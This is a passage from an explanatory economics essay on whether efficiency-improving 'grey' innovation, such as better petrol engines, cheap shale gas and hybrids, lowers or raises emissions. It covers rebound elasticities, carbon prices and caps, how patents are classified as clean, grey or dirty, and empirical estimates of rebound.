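The patent record is consistent with this account. Renewable energy's share of US patent applications fell from 1.9 percent in 2009 to 0.8 percent in 2016, and green electricity filings by US inventors fell from 2,955 to 860 over the same period. The ratio of renewable to fossil-fuel patents also fell sharply in Canada, France and Germany. France and Germany do not extract shale gas, but their inventors sell abroad, and the American boom and new supplies from Russia affected gas in Europe.

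Other things could have caused the decline, so Acemoglu and colleagues also compared up to 32 countries from 1978 to 2016. A 1 percent higher gas price was associated with a ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents about 0.25 percent higher two years later, which they present as a correlation. They doubt that cheap Chinese solar panels were the main cause of the US decline, because wind patents fell too, but they accept that inventors may have been running out of easy ideas.

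The correlation is too weak to explain the whole decline. It implies that halving the price of gas would lower the ratio by about 16 percent, but the US ratio fell by about 31 percent between 2006–2010 and 2011–2015. In the simulation it falls by 29 percent, which Acemoglu and colleagues count in the model's favour because they had not fitted it to these figures. But the simulated boom has nearly twice the effect on research that the price comparison supports. The comparison may understate the effect, since it removes any response shared by all countries, and inventors respond to world markets.

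*Does the Shale Gas Revolution Hinder Clean Energy Innovation?* (Lazkano, Feng and Ayasli, 2025) uses patents from 1978 to 2018 and estimates that the shale gas boom lowered the ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents by 1.60. That is more than the US ratio of 1.47 that Acemoglu and colleagues report for 2006–2010. If the two teams count patents in similar ways, green patenting would have had to keep rising steeply without shale gas for this estimate to hold. Both teams found an effect in the same direction, but its size is still quite uncertain.

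Supporters of gas can object that it helps wind and solar, because gas plants can quickly make up for a calm or cloudy hour. When Acemoglu and colleagues added a hybrid source that combines gas and renewables to their model, emissions fell more in the short run, but green innovation still declined for reasonable parameter values.

Whether the boom was bad overall depends partly on how much weight future wellbeing gets. If future wellbeing is discounted at 1 percent a year, the boom causes a loss equivalent to 1.5 percent of yearly consumption under the older policies, and 0.4 percent with a permanent Inflation Reduction Act. At discount rates above about 2 percent, the boom is a net gain under the older policies. It is also close to neutral for Americans if they count only climate damage at home.

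In the model, however, a gas boom always raises welfare under the best policy, which is again a carbon tax plus a subsidy for green research. The best subsidy is around 70 percent without the boom, and 25 percentage points higher in the boom's early decades. The critics' case is therefore strongest against grey innovation that comes without a matching push for clean research.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that other intermediate solutions may have similar effects, but they tested only gas. An efficient engine fits the argument well because it makes petrol cars cheaper to run, which protects the market for better petrol cars. Carbon capture fits less well. It preserves the market for boilers and turbines, but it makes their electricity more expensive unless somebody else pays. Critics also fear that the mere promise of capture delays emissions cuts. The argument is weakest for batteries,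 which can enlarge the market for solar panels as well as for coal plants.

### Lost savings, higher use and delay

People often treat three claims as one: that some of the expected saving is lost, that total energy use rises, and that the move to clean technology is delayed.

Almost everybody accepts that some of the savings from efficiency are lost, but they disagree about how much. A government that believes only some are lost should expect less from its efficiency policies but has no reason to drop them.

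Backfire occurs when efficiency gains raise total energy use. Growing energy use is not enough to establish it, because use might have grown anyway. The Breakthrough Institute puts growth in the world economy at about 3 percent a year and the historical decline in energy per unit of output at 1 to 1.5 percent. At those rates, energy use rises by 1.5 to 2 percent a year, whether efficiency is slowing the increase or causing part of it. If efficiency does cause backfire, a rising carbon price can counteract it. Sorrell recommends one that keeps the cost of energy services roughly constant as efficiency improves.

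Delay can raise total emissions even when fuel use falls every year, as with a retrofitted power plant that runs for too long. Rebound makes this happen sooner. Suppose the driver from the earlier example would have replaced the old petrol car with an electric one after eight years, and ignore the emissions from charging. With the new engine and no extra trips, the petrol car could run for ten years before its emissions exceeded the old car's eight-year total. With the extra trips, it reaches that total after about nine years and one month, so rebound removes almost half of the two years gained. If the lower running costs lead the driver to keep the petrol car for ten years, total emissions are 17,600 kilograms instead of 16,000.

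## The case that the effect depends on demand, prices and rivals

The driver with the new engine could end up emitting less than before or more, depending on how many extra trips they made and how long the car stayed on the road. On the conditional view, grey innovation in general can likewise raise or lower emissions, and economists can write down the conditions for each outcome.

### When a better engine burns more fuel

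Let e be the fuel a car needs per kilometre, p the price of fuel, and S the distance people choose to drive, which depends on the fuel cost of a kilometre, p × e. Total fuel use is then

F = e × S(p × e)

A better engine lowers e, which affects fuel use twice. Each kilometre takes less fuel, but it also costs less, so people drive further. If a 1 percent fall in the cost per kilometre always raises distance by about h percent, S is proportional to (p × e)^(−h). At a given fuel price, F is then proportional to

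e^(1−h)

Efficiency therefore saves fuel when the elasticity h is below 1 and backfires when h is above 1. At exactly 1, drivers spend the same amount on petrol whatever a kilometre costs, and since the price of a litre hasn't changed, they buy the same number of litres.

If an engine needs 10 percent less fuel to do the same work and h is 0.3, fuel use is multiplied by 0.9^0.7, or 0.929, so it falls by about 7.1 percent. It would have fallen by 10 percent if the engine were used no more than before, so the rebound is 29 percent. If h is 1.2, fuel use is multiplied by 0.9^(−0.2) and rises by about 2.1 percent, a rebound of 121 percent. For very small improvements, the rebound is h.

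In a 2006 working paper with John Dimitropoulos, Sorrell derives the same condition and splits the response into changes in the number of machines, their size and how much people use them. Backfire requires these responses to add up to more than 1. A household won't run an efficient fridge for more hours, but it may buy a bigger one or keep a second. Studies of driving usually count only kilometres, so they miss people who switch to heavier cars or stop sharing lifts.

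The elasticity also falls as people get enough of something. Rebound from better heating should drop quickly once a home is warmer than about 22°C, and it tends to be larger in poor households, which are further from that temperature. This fits the exception Jevons made for homes. A family wants only so much warmth, while a Scottish ironmaster with cheaper iron could find customers all over the world.

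### When fuel is a small part of the cost

People respond to the full cost of a trip, and fuel is only part of it. If fuel makes up a share s of the full cost, and H measures how strongly distance responds to that full cost, then

h = s × H

Backfire now requires H to exceed 1/s. In Lovins's example, petrol was a fifth of the cost of driving, so backfire would require an H above 5. The threshold would be somewhat lower for people who already own the car.

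But even an owner has to spend time on every extra trip. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos cite figures for American car travel in which the driver's time was worth more than three times the running costs and more than six times the fuel. Fuel was therefore at most about an eighth of the combined cost of running the car and the driver's time, so H would have to be above 8 for backfire. If fuel were the only cost, an H of 1.2 would be enough. With fuel at an eighth of the cost and the same H of 1.2, an engine that uses 10 percent less fuel makes a trip only 1.25 percent cheaper, and total fuel use falls by about 8.6 percent.

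As wages rise, time becomes a larger part of the cost of driving, so the rebound from more efficient engines should shrink. But rising wages also lead people to buy machines that use energy to save time, such as cars instead of bicycles. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos think this shift may have added more to energy use than the ordinary rebound.

The rebound also depends on the price of the equipment. British building rules required efficient boilers that then cost 200 to 300 pounds more than conventional ones. A higher purchase price limits how many machines people buy and how big they are, though not how much they use a machine they already own. A subsidy that makes the efficient model cheaper than the inefficient one can remove this limit, and the rebound may then grow. A study of rural lighting in India found some evidence of this. More efficient computers have long been both cheaper and better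 without a subsidy.

### Electric cars as rivals

So far the driver has had only petrol cars to choose from. In the model from which Aghion and colleagues take their definitions of clean, dirty and grey, a better petrol car can also win buyers from electric ones. The cost of a petrol car together with its fuel is

cost of the car + p × e

Dirty research lowers the first term, while grey research lowers e.

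Two elasticities determine what happens next. One, ε, measures how readily people switch between petrol and electric cars. The other, β, measures how much more they drive when driving in general gets cheaper. If all petrol cars improve together, the model implies that demand for them responds to their full cost with an elasticity of

H = m × ε + (1 − m) × β

where m is the share of spending on driving that goes to electric cars. When there are few electric cars, a better petrol car has few buyers to win from them, and H is close to β. As electric cars spread, H moves towards ε, which Aghion and colleagues assume to be larger.

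Invented values can illustrate the effect of a rival. Suppose ε is 3, β is 0.5 and fuel makes up 40 percent of the cost of a petrol car and its fuel, leaving out time. If electric cars have 5 percent of the market by spending, h is 0.25 and a better petrol engine saves most of the fuel an engineer would expect. At 50 percent, h is 0.7. At 90 percent, h is 1.1 and the same improvement raises fuel use. Better electric cars have therefore made the engine improvement harmful to the climate, but it adds few tonnes of emissions because petrol cars now have only a tenth of the market. The calculation also treats electric cars as free of emissions. If their electricity comes from coal plants, petrol cars do less damage by winning buyers from them.

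Clean innovation lowers emissions in this model only because the model assumes that ε is larger than β. If β were larger, cheaper electric cars would increase driving so much that people would buy more petrol cars as well. Aghion and colleagues also leave out the effect of higher incomes, which they note would add to the rebound if people buy more cars as they get richer.

### Fuel prices and grey research

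In the model, higher fuel prices may encourage or discourage grey research because they can raise or lower drivers' fuel bills. If a maker cuts its cars' fuel consumption by 1 percent, it can charge customers extra, by about 1 percent of their fuel bill, without making them worse off. The reward for grey research is therefore roughly proportional to that bill. When the fuel price rises by 10 percent and h is 0.3, drivers cut back only a little and the bill grows by about 7 percent. If h is 1.2, they cut back so much that the bill shrinks by about 2 percent.

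If improvements are small and all petrol cars are alike, a higher fuel price therefore encourages grey research exactly when h is below 1, which is also when efficiency saves fuel. This agrees with Aghion and colleagues, who expect higher fuel prices to discourage grey research more often when demand for cars is more sensitive to price and when petrol and electric cars are closer substitutes. A fuel tax would then push research in a useful direction even if nobody sorted the inventions first.

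Real manufacturers' cars differ in fuel efficiency, which weakens this result. A tax penalises an efficient petrol car less than an inefficient one, so the efficient car's maker can gain customers from other petrol cars. That raises the maker's reward for both grey and dirty research. Makers of inefficient cars have less reason to do either.

The model's other two predictions are about path dependence. If buyers switch readily enough between cars, firms keep working on the technology they are already good at, whether dirty, grey or clean. Firms also do more clean research when others around them have already done a lot.

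### Gas between coal and wind

The same kind of condition applies to cheap gas, which has a dirtier rival as well as a cleaner one. The power plant figures in Acemoglu and colleagues' study of shale gas give a rough threshold. Emissions fall by 0.57 tonnes when a megawatt-hour from gas replaces one from coal, but rise by 0.43 tonnes when it replaces wind power or meets new demand. Extra gas power therefore lowers emissions only if more than 43 percent of it replaces coal. The same gas plant cannot meet that condition on a grid that has closed its coal plants.

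### What a carbon price changes

Legal Planet (2011), an environmental law blog, recommends offsetting rebound with a carbon price, which makes fossil fuel more expensive. The blog adds that efficiency makes the carbon price easier for consumers to bear, which may help politicians defend it.

The offset is complete only with the kind of rising price that Sorrell recommended. In the earlier example, a new engine cut the fuel cost of a kilometre from 10 cents to 8 and its emissions from 200 grams to 160. A new carbon price of 125 dollars a tonne would add 2 cents and bring the cost back to 10. The driver would have no reason to make extra trips, so emissions would fall by the full fifth. The government would collect 200 dollars a year, the amount the engine would have saved on the old trips.

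Under a constant carbon price, a more efficient engine still makes driving cheaper. If h is constant, the percentage rebound is the same as it would be without the tax. Otherwise it can be larger, because the tax makes fuel a bigger share of the cost of a trip. Total emissions are still lower with the tax, so this isn't an argument against it.

### What a cap changes

Under an emissions cap, the government issues a fixed number of allowances, each permitting one tonne of emissions, and companies trade them. The cap is binding if companies would otherwise emit more than it permits. Suppose a binding cap covers all petrol and h is 1.2. Without the cap, a 10 percent better engine would raise fuel use by 2.1 percent. With the cap, there are no allowances for the extra fuel, so the allowance price rises until petrol costs about 1.8 percent more and drivers buy no more than before. Rebound therefore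 cannot raise emissions under the cap, however strongly people respond to cheaper driving.

But efficiency can't lower them either. If h is 0.3, the better engine reduces demand for allowances and their price falls. Once petrol costs about 22 percent less, drivers use up all the allowances again. In both cases they cover 11 percent more distance on the same amount of fuel, so the rebound is exactly 100 percent. (This assumes that allowances were expensive enough for petrol to get that much cheaper. Otherwise their price falls to zero and emissions drop below the cap.)

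| Innovation | Emissions at a fixed carbon price | Emissions under a binding cap | Allowance price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty | Rise | No change | Rises |
| Grey, h below 1 | Fall | No change | Falls |
| Grey, h above 1 | Rise | No change | Rises |
| Clean | Fall | No change | Falls |

The same logic applies to the other grey technologies. If a power plant under a binding cap captures its carbon dioxide, it needs fewer allowances, and another company can use the spare ones. A battery that charges on coal power raises the price of allowances, and someone else has to emit less.

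In Europe this argument is known as the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise. Sandbag (2016) describes how people use it against efficiency programmes and renewables in industries that the EU's cap already covers. The group nevertheless considers such measures essential to the EU's long-term goal, which was then to cut emissions by 80 to 95 percent by 2050. They might still matter partly because governments choose the cap. If efficiency makes allowances cheap, a lower cap costs less and is easier to pass. Emissions would then fall only if governments lowered the cap, which they may not do.

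Under a cap on power plant emissions, rebound in carbon can also differ from rebound in energy. Efficient fridges can achieve most of their expected energy saving while emissions stay the same, because lower demand for electricity makes allowances cheaper, which lets power companies burn more coal and less gas.

### Caps that cover only part of the economy

If a cap covers electricity but not fuels such as petrol and heating oil, efficiency can still change total emissions by changing how much of the uncapped fuels people burn. The direction is hard to predict. Jarke-Neuert and Perino (2020) found in a theoretical model that more efficient electric devices always raise total emissions under a partial cap. But *Do Renewable Energy Policies Reduce Carbon Emissions?*, a working paper by Jarke and Perino that also has a cap on only one sector, found that more efficient use of electricity reduces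 domestic emissions.

The same two economists built both models, and capped emissions stay fixed in each. The change in total emissions therefore depends on whether efficient devices shift spending and production towards the uncapped sector or away from it. Emissions rise if a household spends its electricity savings on flights that no cap covers, and fall if cheaper electric heating replaces an oil boiler. Here too, there is a condition that determines whether emissions rise or fall, but a government would need to know a good deal about household budgets to apply it.

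Jarke and Perino also found that electric cars reduce emissions when the cap covers electricity but not petrol. The petrol emissions disappear, and the power plants that charge the car cannot exceed their cap. Renewable energy reduces emissions if taxes pay for it, but can increase them if a levy on electricity bills does, because more expensive electricity gives people a reason to use uncapped fuels instead.

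### Missing and weak carbon prices

Carbon prices and caps can control rebound only where they exist and are strong enough to have an effect. The United States, where the shale gas boom took place, has no national carbon price. In the driver's example, controlling the rebound from a single improvement in engines takes a high carbon price, 125 dollars a tonne, and the next improvement would require another increase.

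A legal cap on emissions may do little. If the government issues more allowances than companies need, their price falls towards zero and a better engine has the same effect as it would without a cap. If companies can save the spare allowances, some of the emissions may only come later. Abrell and Rausch, in a discussion paper for the German research institute ZEW, distinguish between whether a carbon market legally exists and whether it is effective. Companies may trade allowances even though other rules and institutions have already determined most of their emissions, so the price affects only the rest.

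The losses from weak climate policy grow when a grey technology improves. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the shale gas boom roughly doubled what the United States could gain by adopting the best climate policy. An agency that funds research on gas turbines or engines therefore has to judge that research by the carbon prices likely to apply while the machines are in use, which may be much lower than those economists recommend.

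## Whether engine and power-plant patents can be sorted into clean, grey and dirty

An agency that wants to treat clean and grey research differently first has to tell them apart. Economists who study past innovation have the same task, and most of them use patents. Examiners give each patent application codes for the technology it describes, so a researcher can sort hundreds of thousands of inventions without reading them. But the codes describe the type of device, and whether it is clean, grey or dirty depends on how it affects emissions.

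### How a patent gets its label

Aghion and colleagues sorted car patents to test their model's predictions. From the European Patent Office's (EPO) worldwide database, they selected inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan. Few owners pay for protection in all three places unless they expect an invention to be valuable, so this removes most trivial patents. It also avoids double counting, because one American patent and two Japanese ones on the same device count as a single invention.

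They then chose codes for each group. These are some of them:

| Group | Code | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | B60L 11 | Electric propulsion with the power supply inside the vehicle |
| Clean | B60K 6 | Hybrids, which combine an electric motor with an engine |
| Clean | H01M 8 | Fuel cells |
| Dirty | F02F | Cylinders and pistons |
| Dirty | F02N | Starting an engine |
| Grey | F02M 39–71 | Fuel injection |
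| Grey | F02D 41 | Electrical control of the fuel supply |

Aghion and colleagues relied heavily on earlier OECD work for the clean codes. The dirty codes cover almost everything in a combustion engine, and the grey codes are a subset of them. They identified the grey codes using EPO work on a new way of tagging climate technologies and interviews with engineers in the car industry.

This gave them 6,419 clean patents and 18,652 dirty ones for 1978–2005, counting grey patents as dirty. Their statistical analysis covers 3,412 patent holders from 1986 to 2005. They call these holders firms, although more than a quarter of the holders in the data were individual inventors. The average holder produced a clean patent about once every 12 years and a dirty one a little less than once every four years.

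Some of the example engine patents are easy to sort. Electronic control of fuel injection saves fuel, whereas a 12-cylinder engine burns more, because fuel consumption rises with the number and size of the cylinders. Cars with 12 cylinders get about 15 miles per gallon, compared with 33.8 for the average new car sold in the United States in 2011.

### Inventions that the codes may misplace

Many engine patents are harder to judge. A better starter counts as purely dirty because its patent class, F02N, is not on the grey list. But a car that saves fuel by switching off its engine at red lights needs a starter that can handle dozens of restarts a day. Conversely, a patent on better fuel injection counts as grey even if a carmaker fits the system to a 12-cylinder engine or uses the gain for more power instead of lower consumption.

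The patent codes that Aghion and colleagues treat as grey probably cover some inventions that reduce smog but save no fuel. *The CO2 Question* (Bolton, Kacperczyk and Wiedemann, 2023) uses a rival scheme, explained in an online document called *Patent Classification*, which reproduces the OECD's 2020 list of environmental patents. That list puts all of these grey codes under air pollution from vehicles, a heading that covers nitrogen oxides and soot. The overlap doesn't make the grey category wrong, because engineers often adjust the fuel supply to reduce both pollution and fuel use.

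The clean list has a similar problem, because it includes fuel cells whether they power a car or a building. Aghion and colleagues also accept that electric and hydrogen cars are only as clean as the electricity or hydrogen they use. They still label these cars clean because they consider it most plausible that renewable sources will supply both in the long run.

Finer patent codes would not necessarily help, because they sort patents by machine part. Aghion and colleagues wanted to separate petrol engines from diesel ones, but of more than 200 subclasses, the engineers they interviewed linked only one mostly to petrol and one mostly to diesel, since parts such as pistons and cylinders are used in both.

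### How the labels change the results

To estimate how inventors respond to fuel prices, Aghion and colleagues calculated a separate fuel price for each firm. These prices differed because countries tax fuel differently and carmakers sell in different countries. For a firm with 30 early patents, 20 in the United States and 10 in Germany, they weighted the American price by two-thirds and the German price by one-third, before adjusting for the size of each economy. They then compared each firm's patents with its fuel price in the previous year, allowing for past research by the firm and by others around it.

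The results are elasticities. An elasticity of 0.97 means that a 10 percent higher fuel price goes with about 10 percent more patents.

| Patents | Fuel-price elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, at baseline | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Dirty including grey, at baseline | −0.57 | 0.15 |
| Clean, after the split | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Grey | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Purely dirty | −0.83 | 0.21 |

Splitting the dirty group shows that expensive fuel discourages purely dirty research more than the baseline estimate implied. Grey research seems to rise a little, but the standard error is larger than the estimate. With fuel 10 percent more expensive, the data are compatible with anything from about 5 percent fewer grey patents to about 11 percent more. In the model, a higher fuel price could increase or reduce grey research, and these data can't establish which happened. The clean estimate also becomes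 less certain after the split, because the calculation must now separate the effects of six kinds of past research that tend to grow together.

The split also changes the apparent effect of public money. Before it, Aghion and colleagues found, to their surprise, that government research subsidies had no detectable effect on clean or dirty patents. After it, 10 percent more subsidy is associated with about 0.8 percent more grey patents, and still has no detectable effect on clean or purely dirty ones. They attribute this to most of the money being for energy efficiency. A government looking only at clean and dirty totals could have concluded that its subsidies did nothing, when they were probably paying for a small amount of grey research.

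David Popp's 2002 study of US energy patents and Crabb and Johnson's 2010 study of the US car industry had earlier counted efficiency as clean. For comparison, Aghion and colleagues averaged their clean and grey fuel-price elasticities, weighting them by the number of patents in each group. The average rises from about 0.4 to about 0.6 over the period, which is similar to Crabb and Johnson's estimate of around 0.4. Given the two elasticities, the rise implies that clean patents grew from about a fifth of the combined group to more than half, not that inventors became more sensitive to fuel prices.

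A 10 percent rise in fuel prices increases "clean" innovation by 8 to 10 percent if fuel injection is left out, but by only 4 to 6 percent if it is included. Both figures come from the same inventions, so anyone working out how high a carbon tax should be needs to check which definition of "clean" an estimate uses.

The estimates also depend on the choice of data. When Aghion and colleagues used fuel taxes instead of fuel prices, the baseline elasticities shrank to 0.40 for clean patents and −0.23 for dirty ones. When they used a sample starting in 1991, the clean estimate held up at 0.81, but the dirty one fell to −0.24 and was no longer statistically significant. With their preferred statistical method, both effects kept the same sign in all these checks, although an older method gave no clear result for clean patents. They also found that higher electricity prices go with fewer clean patents.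 This makes it less likely that general concern about the climate explains the results, since such concern would probably raise fuel and electricity prices together.

### Whether grey research leads firms to clean research

Grey research would be easier to defend if engineers who make petrol cars more efficient learned things that helped them build electric ones. Aghion and colleagues found some support for this. They compared each firm's new patents with the total of its past patents, reducing the weight of older ones by 20 percent a year.

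Doubling a firm's stock of grey patents is associated with about 14 percent more clean patents (an elasticity of 0.185) and about 9 percent fewer purely dirty ones (−0.141). A firm's past research on purely dirty technology shows no such link to clean patents (−0.011). What a carmaker learns from saving fuel may therefore be more useful for clean technology than what it learns from other work on engines. But the same doubling is also associated with about 34 percent more grey patents, so firms that do grey research mostly go on to do more of it.

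The statistical evidence for the link to clean patents is also weak. If there were no link, an estimate at least this far from zero would still turn up about 8 percent of the time. The evidence for the link to fewer purely dirty patents is much stronger.

Even a firm link would not show that a carmaker's engineers had moved on to fully electric cars. Hybrids count as clean here, and they contain petrol engines, so a carmaker that is good at fuel injection has an obvious reason to work on them.

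The estimates also cannot show that grey research caused the clean research. The method accounts for lasting differences between firms, but not for changes in their plans. A firm that expects stricter climate rules might improve its engines first and turn to electric motors a few years later. It might have turned to them sooner if its engineers had not been busy with engines. A better test would need an event that increased grey research in some firms for reasons unrelated to their plans for electric cars.

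Bolton and colleagues found the opposite pattern in European patents from all industries for 2005–2020. Firms with more past patents on the efficiency of fossil-fuel technology went on to file fewer green ones. For the green share of a firm's patents, however, they found this relationship when comparing firms in the same industry, but not when following the same firm over time. An oil-services company, for example, may file few solar-panel patents whether or not it has just improved its drilling equipment.

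Their example is the car industry, where new entrants such as Tesla and BYD led the move to electric cars, while established carmakers responded by making their vehicles more carbon-efficient. This is some evidence against the idea that grey research is a stepping stone to clean research, though engine research may still have helped the established firms once they started to build electric cars. On this evidence, a funding agency shouldn't count on grey research turning into clean research later.

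### Power plants without a dirty group

Lanzi, Haščič and Johnstone (2012), in *The Determinants of Invention in Electricity Generation Technologies*, studied power plants in 11 OECD countries from 1978 to 2008. They used a list of patent codes that Lanzi, Verdolini and Haščič had published the year before. Those three had reviewed ways to generate electricity more efficiently from fossil fuels, turned them into keywords and searched for matching codes. The list includes gas turbines, improved boilers and combined-cycle plants, which use the waste heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine.

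This scheme classes every fossil-fuel patent as grey, so it has no purely dirty group for comparison. It can show whether inventors are working on efficient fossil plants or on renewables, but not whether they have moved from making gas turbines cheaper to making them more efficient. One invention may well do both.

As the price of oil rises, renewable patents keep increasing, while patents on efficient fossil plants increase at first and then decline. Lanzi and colleagues explain that expensive fuel makes it worthwhile to waste less, but if it gets expensive enough, inventors switch from fossil fuels to renewables. Their published coefficients imply that the decline starts when the oil price reaches about 60% of its 2010 level, though because the coefficients are rounded, it could start anywhere between 50% and 80%. The car model allows for a similar turn, because fuel becomes a larger part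 of the cost as its price rises, and demand then responds more strongly.

The evidence for the turning point is thin. It rests on 123 observations, and the analysis does not allow for changes that affected every country at the same time. Energy patents rose sharply after governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and those on fossil plants declined in the following decade, while oil was getting more expensive. Inventors may therefore have been responding to climate policy rather than to the oil price. The analysis also relies on the price of oil, which generated less than 3 percent of OECD electricity in 2010. Lanzi and colleagues used the oil price because gas prices tend to follow it, but they left out the price of coal, which does not follow it.

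Public research money affected power-plant patents differently from car patents. It was associated with more patents on renewables and nuclear power, but had no detectable effect on patents for efficient fossil plants. The finding that subsidies mainly produce grey innovation therefore applies to the car industry and to the research governments were funding there.

### The official climate tags

Researchers who don't want to draw up their own list can use the official climate tags, whose codes begin with Y02. The EPO developed them with outside partners including the IEA, which says that experts helped to define the categories. The tags are now part of the Cooperative Patent Classification, which the European and US patent offices share. Its *General Tagging of New Technological Developments* limits them to documents that already have an ordinary code. According to the EPO, examiners design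 search algorithms that look for particular codes and keywords, so they don't tag each patent by hand.

The tags cover all three technologies that are hard to classify. The Cooperative Patent Classification's *Climate Change Mitigation Technologies Related to Transportation* has separate tags for more efficient combustion engines and engine management, alongside tags for hybrids and electric-car batteries. Carbon dioxide capture has a tag in the Cooperative Patent Classification's *Capture, Storage, Sequestration or Disposal of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Patent Classification Explorer's *Y02E 60/00* lists the tag for battery storage under technologies with a "potential or indirect contribution" to reducing emissions.

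Anyone who counts every Y02 patent as clean will count a better petrol engine as clean. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out the engine tags, which have their own numbers. The Y02 tags were meant to identify technologies that can reduce emissions in use, which grey innovations can do by definition. They were not meant to measure the effect on total emissions.

Bolton and colleagues object that people often use the OECD's green list, which draws on these tags, without making that separation. Their scheme has three groups. Green technologies emit no carbon dioxide and may replace ones that do. "Brown efficiency" technologies make fossil fuels go further, so they are grey in the sense used here. "General efficiency" covers things like better lighting. Companies in their data filed 162,039 green patents and 63,689 brown ones at the EPO between 2005 and 2020. Counting the brown patents as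 green would make green innovation look up to 40 percent larger.

The distinction affects a dispute about energy companies. Cohen and co-authors reported in 2022 that US energy companies do more green research than companies in other industries, and took this as evidence against path dependence. Bolton and colleagues reply that the green patents in that study include many they would call brown efficiency. They confirm that some energy industries have high green shares, but find that within an industry, companies with higher emissions do less green research.

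Their scheme also has problems. *Patent Classification* puts carbon dioxide capture and hybrids in the green group, although a coal plant with capture still burns coal and a hybrid still has an engine. To check the scheme, Bolton and colleagues looked for words typical of their green patents but not of the OECD's. They found "MRI" and "magnetometer", and took these as signs of research on nuclear fusion. The same words describe hospital scanners, so the green group may contain some medical equipment.

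| Scheme | Efficient engines | Hybrid cars | Carbon dioxide capture | Grid batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | Grey, within dirty | Clean | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bolton and colleagues | Brown efficiency | Green | Green | Green |
| Official Y02 tags | Climate technology | Climate technology | Climate technology | Climate technology |

### Hybrids on the road

All these schemes treat hybrids as clean or as a climate technology. This is hard to defend for ordinary hybrids, which can't be plugged in and so get all their energy from petrol. The electric motor and battery help them use less petrol per kilometre, which also makes them cheaper to run, so they fit the definition of grey innovation just as well as fuel injection does.

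In *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2021) partly solve this problem. They keep hybrids in the clean group but don't count them as a breakthrough, because hybrids still depend on the combustion engine. They use car patents from 2000 to 2016 to study rules that limit the average emissions of the new cars a manufacturer sells. A manufacturer can meet such a limit with better engines, hybrids or electric cars, so it isn't obvious which kind of research the rules encourage.

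Rozendaal and Vollebergh measured how far the average manufacturer still had to cut emissions per kilometre to meet the latest announced target, counting only targets that were mandatory and stricter than what manufacturers already achieved. They found that tighter targets led to more clean patents, mainly on electric cars and fuel cells. A total count of clean patents would not have shown whether the increase came from these technologies or from hybrids. They found no evidence that tighter targets reduced research on engines.

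Plug-in hybrids are harder to classify because their emissions depend on how often drivers charge them. In 2025 the campaign group Transport & Environment compared official test results with fuel-use data from about 800,000 European cars. According to the tests, plug-in hybrids emit about 75 percent less carbon dioxide than petrol and diesel cars, but on the road they emitted only 19 percent less. The tests assumed that drivers cover 84 percent of their distance in electric mode. The real figure was 27 percent, and the engine often came on even in electric mode.

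With a 75 percent cut, people would have to drive four times as far before total emissions returned to their old level. With a 19 percent cut, 23 percent more driving is enough, even without counting emissions from the power plants that charge the car. The average plug-in hybrid on European roads is therefore much closer to an efficient petrol car than to an electric one. A driver who charges every night may still have a nearly clean car, but the same patent covers that car and the average one.

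In 2023 the EU adopted a rule that new cars sold from 2035 must emit no carbon dioxide from the exhaust, which excludes plug-in hybrids along with petrol cars. Research on hybrids could therefore delay electric cars in Europe only until 2035. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a 90 percent cut instead, which would let carmakers keep selling some plug-in hybrids if they compensated for the remaining emissions through low-carbon steel and cleaner fuels. Hybrids could then compete with electric cars for longer, so the same research would carry a greater risk of delay.

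### Whether the labels predict emissions

If the labels work, they should help predict how emissions change after an invention. Bolton and colleagues tested this by comparing companies' patents with their emissions one, three and five years later. Green patents did not predict lower emissions for the companies that filed them. Brown efficiency patents were followed by lower emissions per dollar of sales, but sales grew so much that the companies' total emissions rose.

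Part of this increase, which looks like backfire, may come from companies taking business from each other. In the same industries, companies that did not innovate had lower emissions afterwards, mostly because they sold less. When a more efficient company wins customers from a wasteful one, its own emissions can rise while the industry's total emissions fall.

For engines, the test also misses most of the emissions, because a carmaker's factories emit far less than its customers do when they drive. Data on emissions from the use of products begin only in 2017. Five years is also a short time to judge green patents, since many of the technologies were still prototypes. Researchers have to measure how people use the cars to find out how much of a better engine's saving remains.

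## How much of an efficiency gain is lost to extra use

An efficiency gain can lose part of its saving in four ways. People use the same device more, they spend the money they save on other things, cheaper fuel leads other people to use more of it, and the whole economy may grow faster. As researchers include more of these effects, their estimates of the loss tend to get larger and less reliable.

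### More use of the same device

Researchers usually estimate this direct rebound from how drivers respond to petrol prices. If people drive 2 percent less when petrol costs 10 percent more, extra driving should cancel about 20 percent of the fuel savings expected from a small gain in efficiency.

The best studies follow the same drivers or places over time. Comparisons between places with cheap and expensive petrol at a single moment tend to find much larger effects, but they are less reliable because the places also differ in other ways. Estimates vary widely even among the studies that Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues trusted most. Manuel Frondel and Colin Vance compared the same German households across years between 1997 and 2009, and their estimate implies a rebound of about 46 percent. Gillingham used a petrol price shock to study new cars in California between 2001 and 2009 and found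 a rebound of 23 percent. Small and Van Dender used US data from 1966 to 2001 and found only 4.5 percent for the last five years, though the effect had been larger before.

Some of this variation is probably real. Germany has better public transport than the United States, so its drivers can more easily leave the car at home. Within a few months people can only change their trips, but over several years they can buy a different car or move closer to work, so the long-run response is probably larger. Most estimates of the long-run response depend on strong assumptions, so Gillingham and colleagues rely on shorter-run estimates. For driving and household electricity in rich countries, they put direct rebound at 5 to 40 percent, with most studies between 5 and 25. Studies of poorer countries most often find 10 to 40 percent, but their data are much weaker.

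These figures assume that people respond to a more efficient car as much as they would to cheaper petrol. Drivers see the petrol price every time they fill up but may hardly notice a better engine, in which case the figures are too high. The evidence is split. Gillingham found a weaker response to efficiency than to price, Joshua Linn found a stronger one, and Frondel and Vance found no difference. In another study of new cars in California, Gillingham looked at a policy that changed car prices, which led people to buy different cars and drive them more. His results implied a rebound of about 15 percent, within the usual range.

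### Gains taken as power and weight

Studies of driving leave out what manufacturers do with a better engine before the car is sold. Knittel (2011) reports in *Automobiles on Steroids* that the average fuel economy of new US passenger cars rose by less than 6.5 percent between 1980 and 2004, while their average horsepower rose by 80 percent and their weight by 12 percent. Buyers also switched to light trucks, which grew from about 20 percent of sales to more than half.

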